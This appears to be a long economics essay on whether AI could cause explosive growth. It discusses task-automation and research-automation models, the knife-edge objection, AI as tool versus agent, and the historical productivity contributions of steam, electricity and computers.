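Automation usually takes over particular tasks rather than making machines in general a better substitute for people. Aghion and his co-authors therefore divide production into many tasks, each of which people do until a machine can. The tasks are complements, so the ones that people still do limit total output.

In this model, each newly automated task raises the capital share, which is the share of income that goes to the owners of machines. But machine-made goods also become cheaper, and people don't buy enough more of them to make up for the lower price, which reduces the capital share. These two effects can balance. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at 2 percent and the capital share at about one third, even though people end up doing almost none of the tasks. Workers still earn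 about two thirds of income because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive.

In the long run, growth in this model is simple to calculate:

growth rate = fraction of remaining tasks automated each year ÷ (1 − elasticity)

The table uses an elasticity of 0.5, 20 percent saving, 5 percent depreciation and machines that each do one unit of work a year.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth | Capital share |
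|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2% | 35% |
| 2 percent | 4% | 45% |
| 5 percent | 10% | 75% |

Growth cannot exceed 15 percent in this example, because at that rate the capital share reaches 100 percent and the economy becomes Y = AK.

This model can explain why growth stayed steady through two centuries of automation. In the model, the disagreement about AI is over how fast it will automate the remaining tasks, and for how long. If AI automates them at the pace of earlier technologies, growth stays where it is. If it automates them five times as fast, growth is five times as high for as long as that pace continues. If it automates a large batch of tasks and then stalls, it raises the level of output without a lasting increase in growth.

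Such a level effect could be enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy where people remain necessary for a tenth of all tasks, while machines do the rest almost without limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Production works like a job with many steps in sequence. Nine tenths of the steps now take no time, and ten times as many people work on each of the others. If the change took 15 years, output would grow by 36 percent a year and then stop growing. Over 50 years, growth would be about 10 percent a year, and over a century about 5 percent.

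Explosive growth therefore does not require a growth effect, and would not prove that one had occurred. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument because nobody knows how many tasks would resist automation. The argument also depends on machines supplying nearly unlimited work. If AI could supply only nine times as much work on each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold.

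Steady growth in the task model also depends on the assumption that technology improves only by automating more tasks. But machines also get better at tasks they already do, as tractors did after they replaced horses. Aghion and colleagues find that when the model includes such improvements, either the capital share or the growth rate tends to rise over time. They can reproduce something like recent US experience, a high capital share with slow growth, by alternating 30 years of automation with 30 years without it.

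### Automating research

Research also consists of tasks. In semi-endogenous models, population limits research effort, and automating research tasks removes that limit. Aghion and his co-authors find that the result again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between research tasks.

If research tasks are complements, automating some of them once raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because human researchers remain the bottleneck. Continuous automation does raise the growth rate. A fixed number of scientists concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number working on each task keeps rising, as if the scientific workforce were growing. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, even a single round of automation permanently raises growth. If it is above one, growth explodes without further automation, because machines can already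 replace researchers entirely.

An elasticity of one is the easiest case in which to see how automated production and automated research work together. Call the share of production work that machines do *a*, and the share of research work they do *b*. Call the return to research *r*: if research inputs rise by 1 percent, technology eventually improves by *r* percent. Growth accelerates without limit if:

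a + r × b > 1

The left-hand side measures the strength of the loop. An extra 1 percent of capital raises output by *a* percent directly and by a further *r* × *b* percent through research. The extra output then funds more capital. If the total rise in output is above 1 percent, each round of the loop is larger than the last, and if it is below 1 percent, the rounds shrink until the effect dies away.

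Aghion and colleagues derive this condition in a slightly different form and conclude that a singularity might not need full automation. The economist Philip Trammell later found a mistake in their proof and supplied a correct one. Erdil and Besiroglu reach the same condition for the case where machines do all research. They take *r* to be 0.32, from a study of the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so *a* must be above 0.68.

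With *r* at 0.32, growth would therefore not explode even if machines did every research task, as long as people still did more than about a third of the work of production. Close to that threshold, however, growth is very sensitive to automation. The table shows long-run growth of total output when machines do all research and the population grows by 1 percent a year.

| Share of production work done by machines | Long-run growth |
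|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.0% |
| 0.50 | 2.8% |
| 0.60 | 5.0% |
| 0.65 | 11.7% |
| 0.67 | 33% |
| above 0.68 | accelerates without limit |

Raising the share from 0.35 to 0.60 adds 3 percentage points to growth, and raising it by another 0.08 makes growth explosive. Under these assumptions, if automation had doubled an economy's growth rate, the economy would be fairly close to that threshold. A lasting, moderate rise in growth would require automation to stop within a narrow range.

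This conclusion is weaker when tasks are complements. In that case, Aghion and his co-authors find that explosive growth requires machines to do every task, because any tasks left to people eventually hold back the rest. The gap between moderately faster growth and explosive growth could then be large.

The return to research also varies between fields, and it may be much higher for AI software than for the whole economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. They identify two feedback loops. The technological loop runs between research sectors, as when better software helps design better chips, which help develop better software. In the economic loop, research raises output, which funds more research. Growth becomes explosive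 if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

Feedback loops that would each fade out alone can produce accelerating growth when they reinforce each other. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software leads to a further improvement of 0.6 percent in software and 0.5 percent in chips, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips leads to 0.5 percent in each. With software alone, the improvements shrink from 1 percent to 0.6 and then 0.36, and with chips alone they shrink faster. But if both start with a 1 percent improvement and feed each other, software improves by 1.1 percent in the next round and 1.16 in the one after, while chips improve by 1.0 and then 1.05.

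Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop will sustain accelerating AI progress by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. It draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. The estimates are judgments about progress in AI, which could accelerate for some time before the rest of the economy did.

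Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if task automation advances quickly enough. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, by contrast, the acceleration takes decades to become visible. The six-year figure depends on whether recent trends in AI software continue as machines take over the research, and on how much better AI systems can contribute to fields outside software.

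### The knife-edge objection

Some critics argue that these results depend on an implausibly exact assumption. In the Y = AK model, doubling the capital stock exactly doubles output. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, says the model is notorious for its sensitivity to this condition. If doubling capital yields even slightly less than double the output, returns to capital keep diminishing, and growth eventually falls back to a finite rate set by technology. If it yields slightly more, output accelerates towards infinity.

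The objection is correct about the very long run, but that can be a long time away. The table starts from the earlier example with 8.2 percent growth and assumes no technological progress.

| Rise in output when capital doubles | Growth at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 percent | 6.6% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 93 percent | 7.8% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| 100 percent | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
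| 107 percent | 8.6% | 12.5% | 20.7% |

If returns diminish only slightly, the economy still grows at more than twice the historical rate a century later. In practice, that would be a new growth mode, although not an explosive one. Growth falls back to normal within a lifetime only if returns diminish much more, as in the first row.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that returns to capital do not have to be exactly one for growth to explode, because new ideas add to them. With *r* at 0.32 and fully automated research, any returns to capital above 0.68 are enough. At 0.68, doubling the capital stock would raise output by only 60 percent. Growth is therefore explosive over a wide range of values and steady only at a single value.

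Davidson also applies the knife-edge objection to models of steady growth. Most of these models, like Romer's, produce steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that this is true of a wide class of them. The semi-endogenous model avoids the problem only by assuming that population grows at a constant rate, which United Nations projections contradict. Davidson therefore thinks that, without advanced AI, growth is more likely to slow than to continue at 2 percent. The objection can support a forecast of slowing growth, but not one of constant growth.

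The Foundation for American Innovation also disputes the 0.68 threshold, citing the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. But Erdil and Besiroglu took their value of *r* from the same study, so their threshold already allows for ideas becoming harder to find at that rate. Davidson says that research also becomes harder in his report's models, but the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to compensate.

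A better argument in the essay is that *r* might not stay at 0.32. Bloom and his co-authors measured it while research effort was growing by a few percent a year, and it could fall towards zero if effort grew many times faster. If *r* fell to 0.1, returns to capital would have to exceed 0.9. Nobody has data on research effort growing that fast, so existing estimates can't settle the question.

The essay also questions whether increasing returns in one business add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria might become more productive as it grows, but people eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza have limited use in making hamburgers. Peretto's explanation of steady growth relies on the same point. Davidson takes this explanation seriously but notes that Peretto's model implies the number of firms grows faster than the population, while many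 real markets have become more concentrated.

Finally, the essay argues that somebody has to buy what the machines produce, and that an economy whose owners spent all their income on more machines would collapse from overproduction. This doesn't apply to the examples above, where people save 20 percent of output and consume the rest, so their consumption grows as fast as the economy. The owners of capital would do most of the consuming, which creates a serious distribution problem but doesn't stop output from growing.

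Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. According to the think tank's essay, AI will probably speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and growth is unlikely ever to stay at 30 percent.

### What could still run short

The best reason to expect returns to capital below one is that some inputs would not grow with the machines. A country that doubled its factories, computers and AI workers could double its output only if it also had twice the land, energy and minerals. If these inputs earned a constant 10 percent of income, returns to capital would be 0.9, well above Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold.

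But the share of income going to natural resources might not stay constant. If machines could not easily replace resources, that share would rise as resources became scarcer. Nordhaus's result for an elasticity below one would then apply again, with energy or land limiting growth instead of labour, even if machines had replaced every worker.

Aghion and colleagues argue that natural laws could limit growth even with a superintelligent AI. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but power plants improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much further they can improve. If energy is essential, long-run growth depends more on improvements in power plants than on improvements in computers.

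Nordhaus is more optimistic about resources, because technology can reduce the amount that each unit of output requires. The energy needed for one computation fell by a factor of about ten trillion between ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and a modern desktop. Computing is an unusually favourable case, however. Shrinking a computer's parts saves energy without making its answers less useful, but a house that shrank as much could not shelter a family.

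Research may also meet limits that AI cannot remove. Aghion and his co-authors distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. One is that scientists have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. This may not hold back an AI system that can absorb far more knowledge than a person. The other is that people have already found the easiest ideas. In that case, they write, AI could be better than people at finding new ideas, but it would not change which ideas there are to find.

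A superintelligent AI could appear without causing explosive economic growth. Aghion and his co-authors describe an AI that improves its own intelligence without limit, in an economy that also needs physical work. If physical tasks are essential and the AI cannot do much to improve them, output rises only modestly. If it can invent much better ways of doing them, output explodes soon after the AI's intelligence does.

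## Conceptual analysis: AI as a tool or an economic agent

Economists who model AI as a general-purpose technology assume that people use it to do their own work better, while those who model it as a replacement for labour assume that it does the work itself. RAND, a US research organisation, calls the two extremes Tool World, where AI only ever assists people, and Agent World, where AI is fully autonomous and can replace workers completely. An economic agent is anything that decides what work to do and does it, such as an employee or a firm. This distinction may matter more for growth than how impressive AI is, because even an excellent tool needs somebody to use it.

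### The six characteristics

Bekar and colleagues identify general-purpose technologies by six characteristics. Several depend on complementarity, which means that one group's improvements to its technology make other people's technologies more valuable or give other people new opportunities to invent. The table applies each characteristic to the AI systems of late 2026.

| Characteristic | Earlier example | AI |
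|---|---|---|
| It improves together with the technologies that support it | Computers help to design chips, which make better computers | AI models help to write software and design chips for later models |
| It makes many further inventions possible | Electricity led to the computer, which led to the internet | Driverless cars, coding agents, automated legal advice |
| Some of these inventions change the economy, society and politics | Information technology led to social media, which changed political communication | Probably, but most of the change has yet to happen |
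| It has no close substitutes | Most modern equipment cannot run without electricity | No other technology does the same work, but people often can |
| It has uses across the economy | Electricity has many uses; railways have one that most industries need | Writing, programming, research, driving and much else |
| It starts out crude and becomes more complex | The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990 | Chatbots that answered single questions have become agents that carry out long tasks |

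AI already has most of the characteristics of a general-purpose technology. Its effect on economic and political structures is the hardest to judge, since it takes the longest to appear. Bekar and colleagues need this characteristic to distinguish general-purpose technologies from lesser ones, some of which also lead to many inventions without changing how society works. They also warn that a technology can have the potential to become general-purpose and never fulfil it. Hydrogen fuel cells, for example, could have had uses in much of the economy, but nobody has made them efficient enough to spread that far.

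The lack of close substitutes is a harder criterion to apply to AI. Bekar and colleagues use it to exclude the felt-tip pen, since a pencil or ballpoint will usually do instead. They mean substitutes among technologies, and AI passes by that standard. But a person could write most of the memos and computer programs that AI now writes, and the closer AI comes to doing whole jobs, the clearer it is that its nearest substitute is a worker. Steam and electricity also replaced muscle, but they couldn't do the job of a factory's chief engineer.

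### Who invents the applications

Bekar and colleagues define complementarity as an effect on "other agents", whom theorists have taken to be people. Engineers and managers worked out how to rearrange factories for the electric motor, and their counterparts in other industries found its other uses. How soon a general-purpose technology brings benefits therefore depends on how many such people there are and how fast they learn. But none of the six characteristics requires the inventors to be human, so AI could have all six even if it did the inventing itself.

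Suppose a hospital wants to use AI to schedule its operating theatres. Today, somebody who knows the hospital has to notice the opportunity, design the system and persuade the surgeons to use it. An AI agent that could study the hospital's records, find the opportunity and write the software would take over much of the inventing. The hospital would still have to change its routines, but it would no longer have to wait for one of the few people who understand both AI and operating theatres. Aghion and colleagues model AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation, but they also allow that it may change how people create new ideas and technologies.

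The supply of inventors would also change. Raising and training an engineer takes more than twenty years, while another copy of an AI system needs only more hardware. Data centres need few people once they are running. *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (Krugman, 2026) cites an estimate that a typical large campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs between 50 and 150 workers. The same money invested in other industries would, on average, support more than 10,000 jobs. Copies still cost money, however, and Krugman argues that investment in data centres has so far displaced other investment.

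Anton Korinek noted on the podcast Clearer Thinking that business people often say they could produce more if they could find more workers. If AI systems can substitute for workers, a firm can expand by adding only machines.

### From two pilots to none

An early reader of Nordhaus's paper objected that machines can already fly and do very complex calculations, yet people are not obsolete. Nordhaus replied with the example of an aircraft crew. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and cutting it from one to none, as in a drone, makes output per pilot infinite.

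An airline with 100 pilots on duty can fly 50 aircraft if each needs two pilots, and 100 if each needs one. Equipment that lets a pilot fly alone is a tool, because the airline still has to hire pilots to fly more aircraft. If the aircraft need no pilots, the airline can expand as fast as it can buy aircraft.

The example covers only one job, though, and an infinite gain in one job may be a small gain for the economy. If pilots account for a tenth of the cost of a flight, removing them lets the same spending buy about 11 percent more flights, which is a one-time gain, or level effect. Mechanics and air traffic controllers still limit the number of flights. Flying itself can also still require people. If one person on the ground has to supervise every ten drones, the airline needs another supervisor for each ten it adds. Going from one pilot to none changes long-run growth only if something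 similar happens in most of the economy, including in building aircraft and designing better ones.

People might also find new work as fast as machines take over the old. Nordhaus describes this as a race between automating tasks and inventing new ones, an idea he takes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. By the time AI has mastered the tasks of 2016, people may be doing others that nobody had thought of then. He answers that superintelligent machines would take over automation itself, and could then automate tasks faster than new ones appeared. He calls this highly speculative. But new tasks keep people necessary only if people do them better than machines, which becomes less certain as AI becomes more general.

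A recent example from office work resembles the step from two pilots to one. Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did. Output per person would be three and a half times as high, but a government that wanted twice as much of this work would still need about twenty people. Furman also considers what the council should do in future a different and more important question than how to reproduce its past work. His estimate is a personal judgement made with almost no data, and he says that many friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of it.

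### The case for treating AI as a tool

The case for the tool view can hold even if AI is powerful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it transforms society. Two of them made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, comparing AI with electricity and the internet and rejecting its treatment as something like a separate species.

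Kapoor and his co-authors use medicine as their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. If finding a candidate drug takes three years and testing it takes seven, instant discovery cuts the total from ten years to seven. To shorten testing, they want researchers to ask whether computer simulation could replace some of it and whether regulators could work differently. They criticise both people who treat existing institutions as unchangeable and those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle.

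They also doubt that current AI is as autonomous as its test results suggest. Most evaluations use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly on these. Kapoor and his co-authors see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones, where even experts may disagree about what counts as a good result. In their project's first tests, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. These are early results for models that are improving quickly, and the team plans to repeat the tests regularly.

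Organisations also decide how much autonomy to allow an AI system. A self-driving car cannot act as an independent driver in a city that bans it, and Kapoor and his co-authors note that many people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. An AI system may therefore be able to act as an agent for years before anybody lets it. But competition encourages companies to allow more autonomy. RAND finds substantial economic incentives to develop autonomous AI, so a company that requires human approval at every step may lose business to one that does not.

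The bottleneck argument is stronger as a claim about timing than as a claim about long-run growth. If organisations take thirty years to adapt, the acceleration comes later or more gradually, but it may still come. Human organisations would limit growth permanently only if some essential part of adapting remained human work that AI could not speed up. Making laws and earning public trust may be such work, since people might refuse to hand it over even to a system that could do it. Redesigning a company's workflow is less likely to be, because new companies can build theirs around AI from the start.

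### Why AI is not like a million new workers

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) reject the comparison people sometimes make between AI and a large number of new workers arriving at once. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing explosively, but think economic growth of 4 to 5 percent a year is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than growth above 10 percent. Growth that fast would require several demanding assumptions to all hold.

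Comparing AI to new workers is misleading in two respects. AI workers can do only the tasks that AI has mastered, whereas new human workers can, between them, do every kind of job. And once enough AI workers are doing those tasks, adding more is of little use. The economic model in *GATE* (2025) therefore treats adding digital workers to tasks that AI can already do and raising the share of tasks that it can do as separate kinds of progress in automation.

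The table shows an example in which all tasks are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so they are complements. People can move freely to the tasks that AI cannot do, AI workers are as good as people at the rest, and buildings and equipment grow in step with the workforce. Today's workforce and output are each set to 1.

| Total workforce, including AI | Output if all the new workers are people | Output if AI can do 90 percent of tasks | Output if AI can do 50 percent of tasks |
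|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 55 | 4.0 |

If AI can do half of all tasks, doubling the workforce with AI raises output as much as doubling it with people, because the existing workers move to the tasks that AI cannot do. Beyond that point, adding AI workers raises output less than adding people would. Output can never rise more than fourfold, however many AI workers there are, because it is limited by the tasks that only people can do, and each of those has only twice as many people as today. If AI can do 90 percent of tasks, the limit rises to a hundredfold.

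In practice, the paths would probably separate sooner. A programmer cannot quickly become a nurse, and the tasks that AI leaves to people may require them to learn new skills or move.

The comparison also leaves out a feedback loop that could make AI more powerful than new human workers. A single wave of a million human workers raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, whereas the output of AI workers can pay for more AI workers. The loop's effect depends on the share of tasks that AI can do. If AI could do only half of them, additional AI workers would soon add too little output to justify their cost, but if it could do all of them, each new AI worker could be as useful as the last.

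Restrepo examines this last case in "We Won't be Missed", a paper on work and growth after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the summary by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) in *Discussion*, the paper argues that AGI can separate economic growth from human labour, so that growth in computing resources drives progress instead. People could still work in such an economy and add to output, but a shortage of people would no longer hold back growth.

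### Four criteria that people can observe

Much depends on how people use AI, but labels such as "tool" and "agent" invite arguments about the nature of the technology. *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this point about the distinction between technology that automates work and technology that makes workers more productive. Suppose AI takes over half the work of producing legal contracts. If the number of contracts stays the same, lawyers lose half of this work. But if contracts become so cheap that people want three times as many, lawyers have 50 percent more of it. The effect on jobs therefore depends on demand as well as on the software.

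Autonomy is also different from intelligence. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu complains that people confuse the two, even though plants and insects also pursue goals largely by themselves. A simple program that trades shares without supervision is autonomous, but it will not start a new growth mode.

Four more specific questions avoid much of this confusion.

| Question | AI as a tool | AI as an agent | AI agents in late 2026 |
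|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the task? | A person | AI, within a broad aim | People choose the goal, and AI plans many of the steps |
| Who checks the result? | A person | AI or other software | Software where a clear test exists, people elsewhere |
| Who invents the applications? | People in the industries that use it | AI | Mostly people, with help from AI |
| Can output grow without more people? | Only if technology improves | Yes, by adding hardware | For some digital tasks, but not for the whole economy |

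Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, call a system agentic when it takes part in selecting, ordering, carrying out or checking economic actions, and they note that a firm can use AI tools without delegating any of this. Today's agents often meet that definition because they break a goal into steps and correct their own mistakes, though people still choose most of the goals. Gondauri and Batiashvili favour an arrangement in which people remain responsible for goals and unusual cases and keep the final power to stop the system, however much of the work AI does.

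The difficulty of checking AI's work varies most between fields. Moll and Imas cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as evidence that AI's capabilities are already exploding. People had already posed the problem, and a computer can check every line of a formal proof, so AI can try a million approaches without people having to read all the results. A report on economic policy can't be checked this way. If a person has to read every report, their time limits the number of useful reports, even if AI writes each one in a minute.

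Inventing applications is closer to writing the policy report than to proving a theorem. An AI agent can build a product and test whether it works, but no one can be sure that customers want it, or that a hospital's staff will trust it, until people have used it. The rejected research papers suggest that agents were still weak at open-ended invention when Kapoor and his co-authors tested them, although research on AI is only one kind of invention.

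Ordinary tools have raised output per person for 150 years, so growth in output without more people does not by itself show that AI is an agent. An agent differs from a tool in that adding more of the same machines, without changing the technology or staff, keeps raising output in proportion. Adding computing power already has roughly this effect on some tasks that software can check. It does not yet have this effect in Furman's council, where ten people would remain, or in any industry that depends on physical work robots cannot do.

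This last criterion matters most for growth. An AI system that takes every instruction from people could still remove the limit that human labor places on output, if one person's instructions were enough for any amount of work. A highly independent system would not remove that limit if a person had to inspect each result.

This is difficult to measure across the economy. Gondauri and Batiashvili point out that no comparable worldwide data exist on delegated tasks or on how often people override AI systems. Adoption surveys record only whether a firm uses AI, so they don't distinguish a firm with one chatbot from a firm that AI largely runs. Individual firms could learn more from their own records. Suppose a firm doubles its use of computing without adding staff or changing models. AI is acting as an agent there if the amount of finished work that customers accept also doubles, but it is still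 a tool if the extra output is drafts waiting for an employee to deal with them.

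## Economic history: steam, electricity and computers

Steam engines, electric motors and computers were all tools rather than agents. Economic historians have estimated how much each added to growth, and when. Steam and electricity added less than their fame suggests, and took decades to do it. Computers added much more, but the period when they added the most lasted less than a decade.

### Measuring a technology's contribution

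The usual method is growth accounting, which divides growth in labour productivity into contributions from different sources. For a single technology, the calculation is:

contribution = (income share × growth of its capital per worker) + (output share × productivity growth in supplying it)

The first part is the gain from using more of the technology. The income share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of the technology's equipment. Economists assume that equipment earns what it adds to output. The second part is the gain from supplying the technology more cheaply. The output share is the value of its suppliers' sales relative to GDP.

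Crafts (2004) applied this method to Britain in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. Between 1850 and 1870, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 percent a year in factories and mines, and income from the engines was 1.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 percentage points of growth a year.

Crafts calculated how much money better steam engines saved. After inflation, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 in 1870 to £4 in 1910. Britain was by then using about 9.7 million horsepower, so the saving came to £38 million a year, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Spread over 40 years, the saving added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

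A technology with a small income share adds little to growth, however fast it spreads. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year both from 1800 to 1830 and from 1870 to 1910. But steam engines' share of income rose from 0.4 percent in the first period to 2.2 percent in the second, so their use added 0.09 percentage points a year to growth in the second period, up from 0.02 in the first.

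### Steam

The table shows Crafts's estimates of steam's contribution to British labour productivity growth, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Factory and mine engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

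Steam had its largest effect about 80 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. British labour productivity grew very slowly before 1830, and steam accounted for less than a tenth of that growth. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, put labour productivity growth at 0.2 percent a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.3 percent from 1800 to 1830 and 1.1 percent from 1830 to 1860.

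Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Engines before Watt's needed about 30 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. Watt's needed 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and those of the early twentieth century 2. In a typical Lancashire cotton mill, one horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Many businesses therefore kept their water wheels, and in 1830 water still supplied as much power as steam.

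Better steam engines existed but did not suit every user. Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, adopted high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. Lancashire's mills had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so high-pressure engines were not profitable there until a better boiler became available in the 1840s. Early steamships carried so much coal that they had little room for cargo. The longest profitable voyage was still about 3,500 miles in 1870, but by the 1890s steamships could sail profitably from Britain to California.

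Railways spread much faster, and by 1855 their capital stock equalled 30 percent of GDP. Their contribution fell by almost three quarters after 1870, as investment subsided, while the contributions of factory engines and steamships rose. Steam's long influence was thus a series of overlapping booms, much like the overlapping light bulbs that Baily and colleagues describe.

### Electricity and the rebuilt factory

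Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), American factories probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained this delay in an essay comparing the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) later extended his explanation.

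In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. In 1895, one motor in the basement of a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later, with group drive, each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Finally, unit drive gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

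Unit drive let firms redesign the factory. Without heavy shafts overhead, they could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could also arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster, and could alter one department without stopping the others.

Most of these gains required a new factory, and replacing an old one did not pay until it wore out or the savings became large enough. Electricity from utilities also remained expensive until about 1914. In the 1920s, cheap power and favourable conditions for investment led firms to build new plants. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929.

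Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so the cause was probably something that most industries shared. Devine's figures show that manufacturing output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919 and then rose by about half in the 1920s. David and Wright find that this rise was larger in industries that electrified more.

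The labour market also changed as American factories electrified. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States. The First World War and then new laws ended this mass immigration, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Firms hired more carefully, and workers stayed longer. David and Wright argue that the productivity surge came from the combination of new factories and a new labour market, so electrification alone might have produced a smaller one.

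Growth accounting also gives electricity a modest role. Crafts and Woltjer put its contribution to US labour productivity growth at 0.10 percentage points a year from 1899 to 1919, 0.14 in the 1920s and 0.20 from 1929 to 1941. These figures exclude spillovers, which are gains that other industries get from a technology without paying its suppliers for them, such as better factory layouts. Including spillovers raises the estimate for the 1920s to 0.37 points, still less than a sixth of the decade's labour productivity growth. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer likewise find in *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* that productivity growth in this era came from a broad range of industries rather than a few great inventions.

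### Computers and the surge of the late 1990s

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics". Crafts and Woltjer find it more puzzling that anyone expected a larger effect. Computers, software and telecommunications equipment together added 0.77 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth from 1974 to 1995, nearly twice as much as steam did at its peak.

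The surge came a few years later. The table gives figures in percentage points a year, based on estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that Crafts reports.

| Source of growth | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using more computing equipment | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Making it more efficiently | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
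| Labour productivity growth | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

By this measure, computing accounted for all of the acceleration in labour productivity between the early and late 1990s. Its contribution to growth rose by 0.92 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.89-point rise in labour productivity growth, while the rest of the economy contributed almost as much as before.

Crafts and Woltjer estimate that computing's contribution to growth fell from 1.50 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2004 to 0.64 between 2004 and 2012, which was lower than before the surge. Firms added computing equipment more slowly, and manufacturers improved it more slowly. An economist in 2000 could have found good evidence that a new technology had raised the growth rate by almost a percentage point, but would have been wrong to expect the increase to last.

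Part of computing's lead over steam comes from how statisticians measure prices. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as powerful, US statisticians count this as a fall in price and therefore a rise in output. Historians have no equally careful figures for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment added a little less than 0.2 points to computing's contribution, too little to change the ranking.

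### How long the gains took

The three technologies took very different lengths of time to reach their largest measured contribution.

| Technology | Starting point | Best period | Delay | Contribution, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–1870 | 81 years | 0.41 |
| Electricity, United States | First sale of power, 1882 | 1919–1929 | 37 years | 0.37 with spillovers |
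| Computers, United States | Microchip, 1959 | 1995–2004 | 36 years | 1.50 |

These delays depend on the starting point chosen. Excluding spillovers would move electricity's peak to 1929–1941 and lengthen its delay by ten years. Crafts and Woltjer call computing the exception to the rule that such technologies take a long time to affect growth, since it was already contributing a great deal in the 1970s and 1980s. But computing took about as long as electricity to reach its peak.

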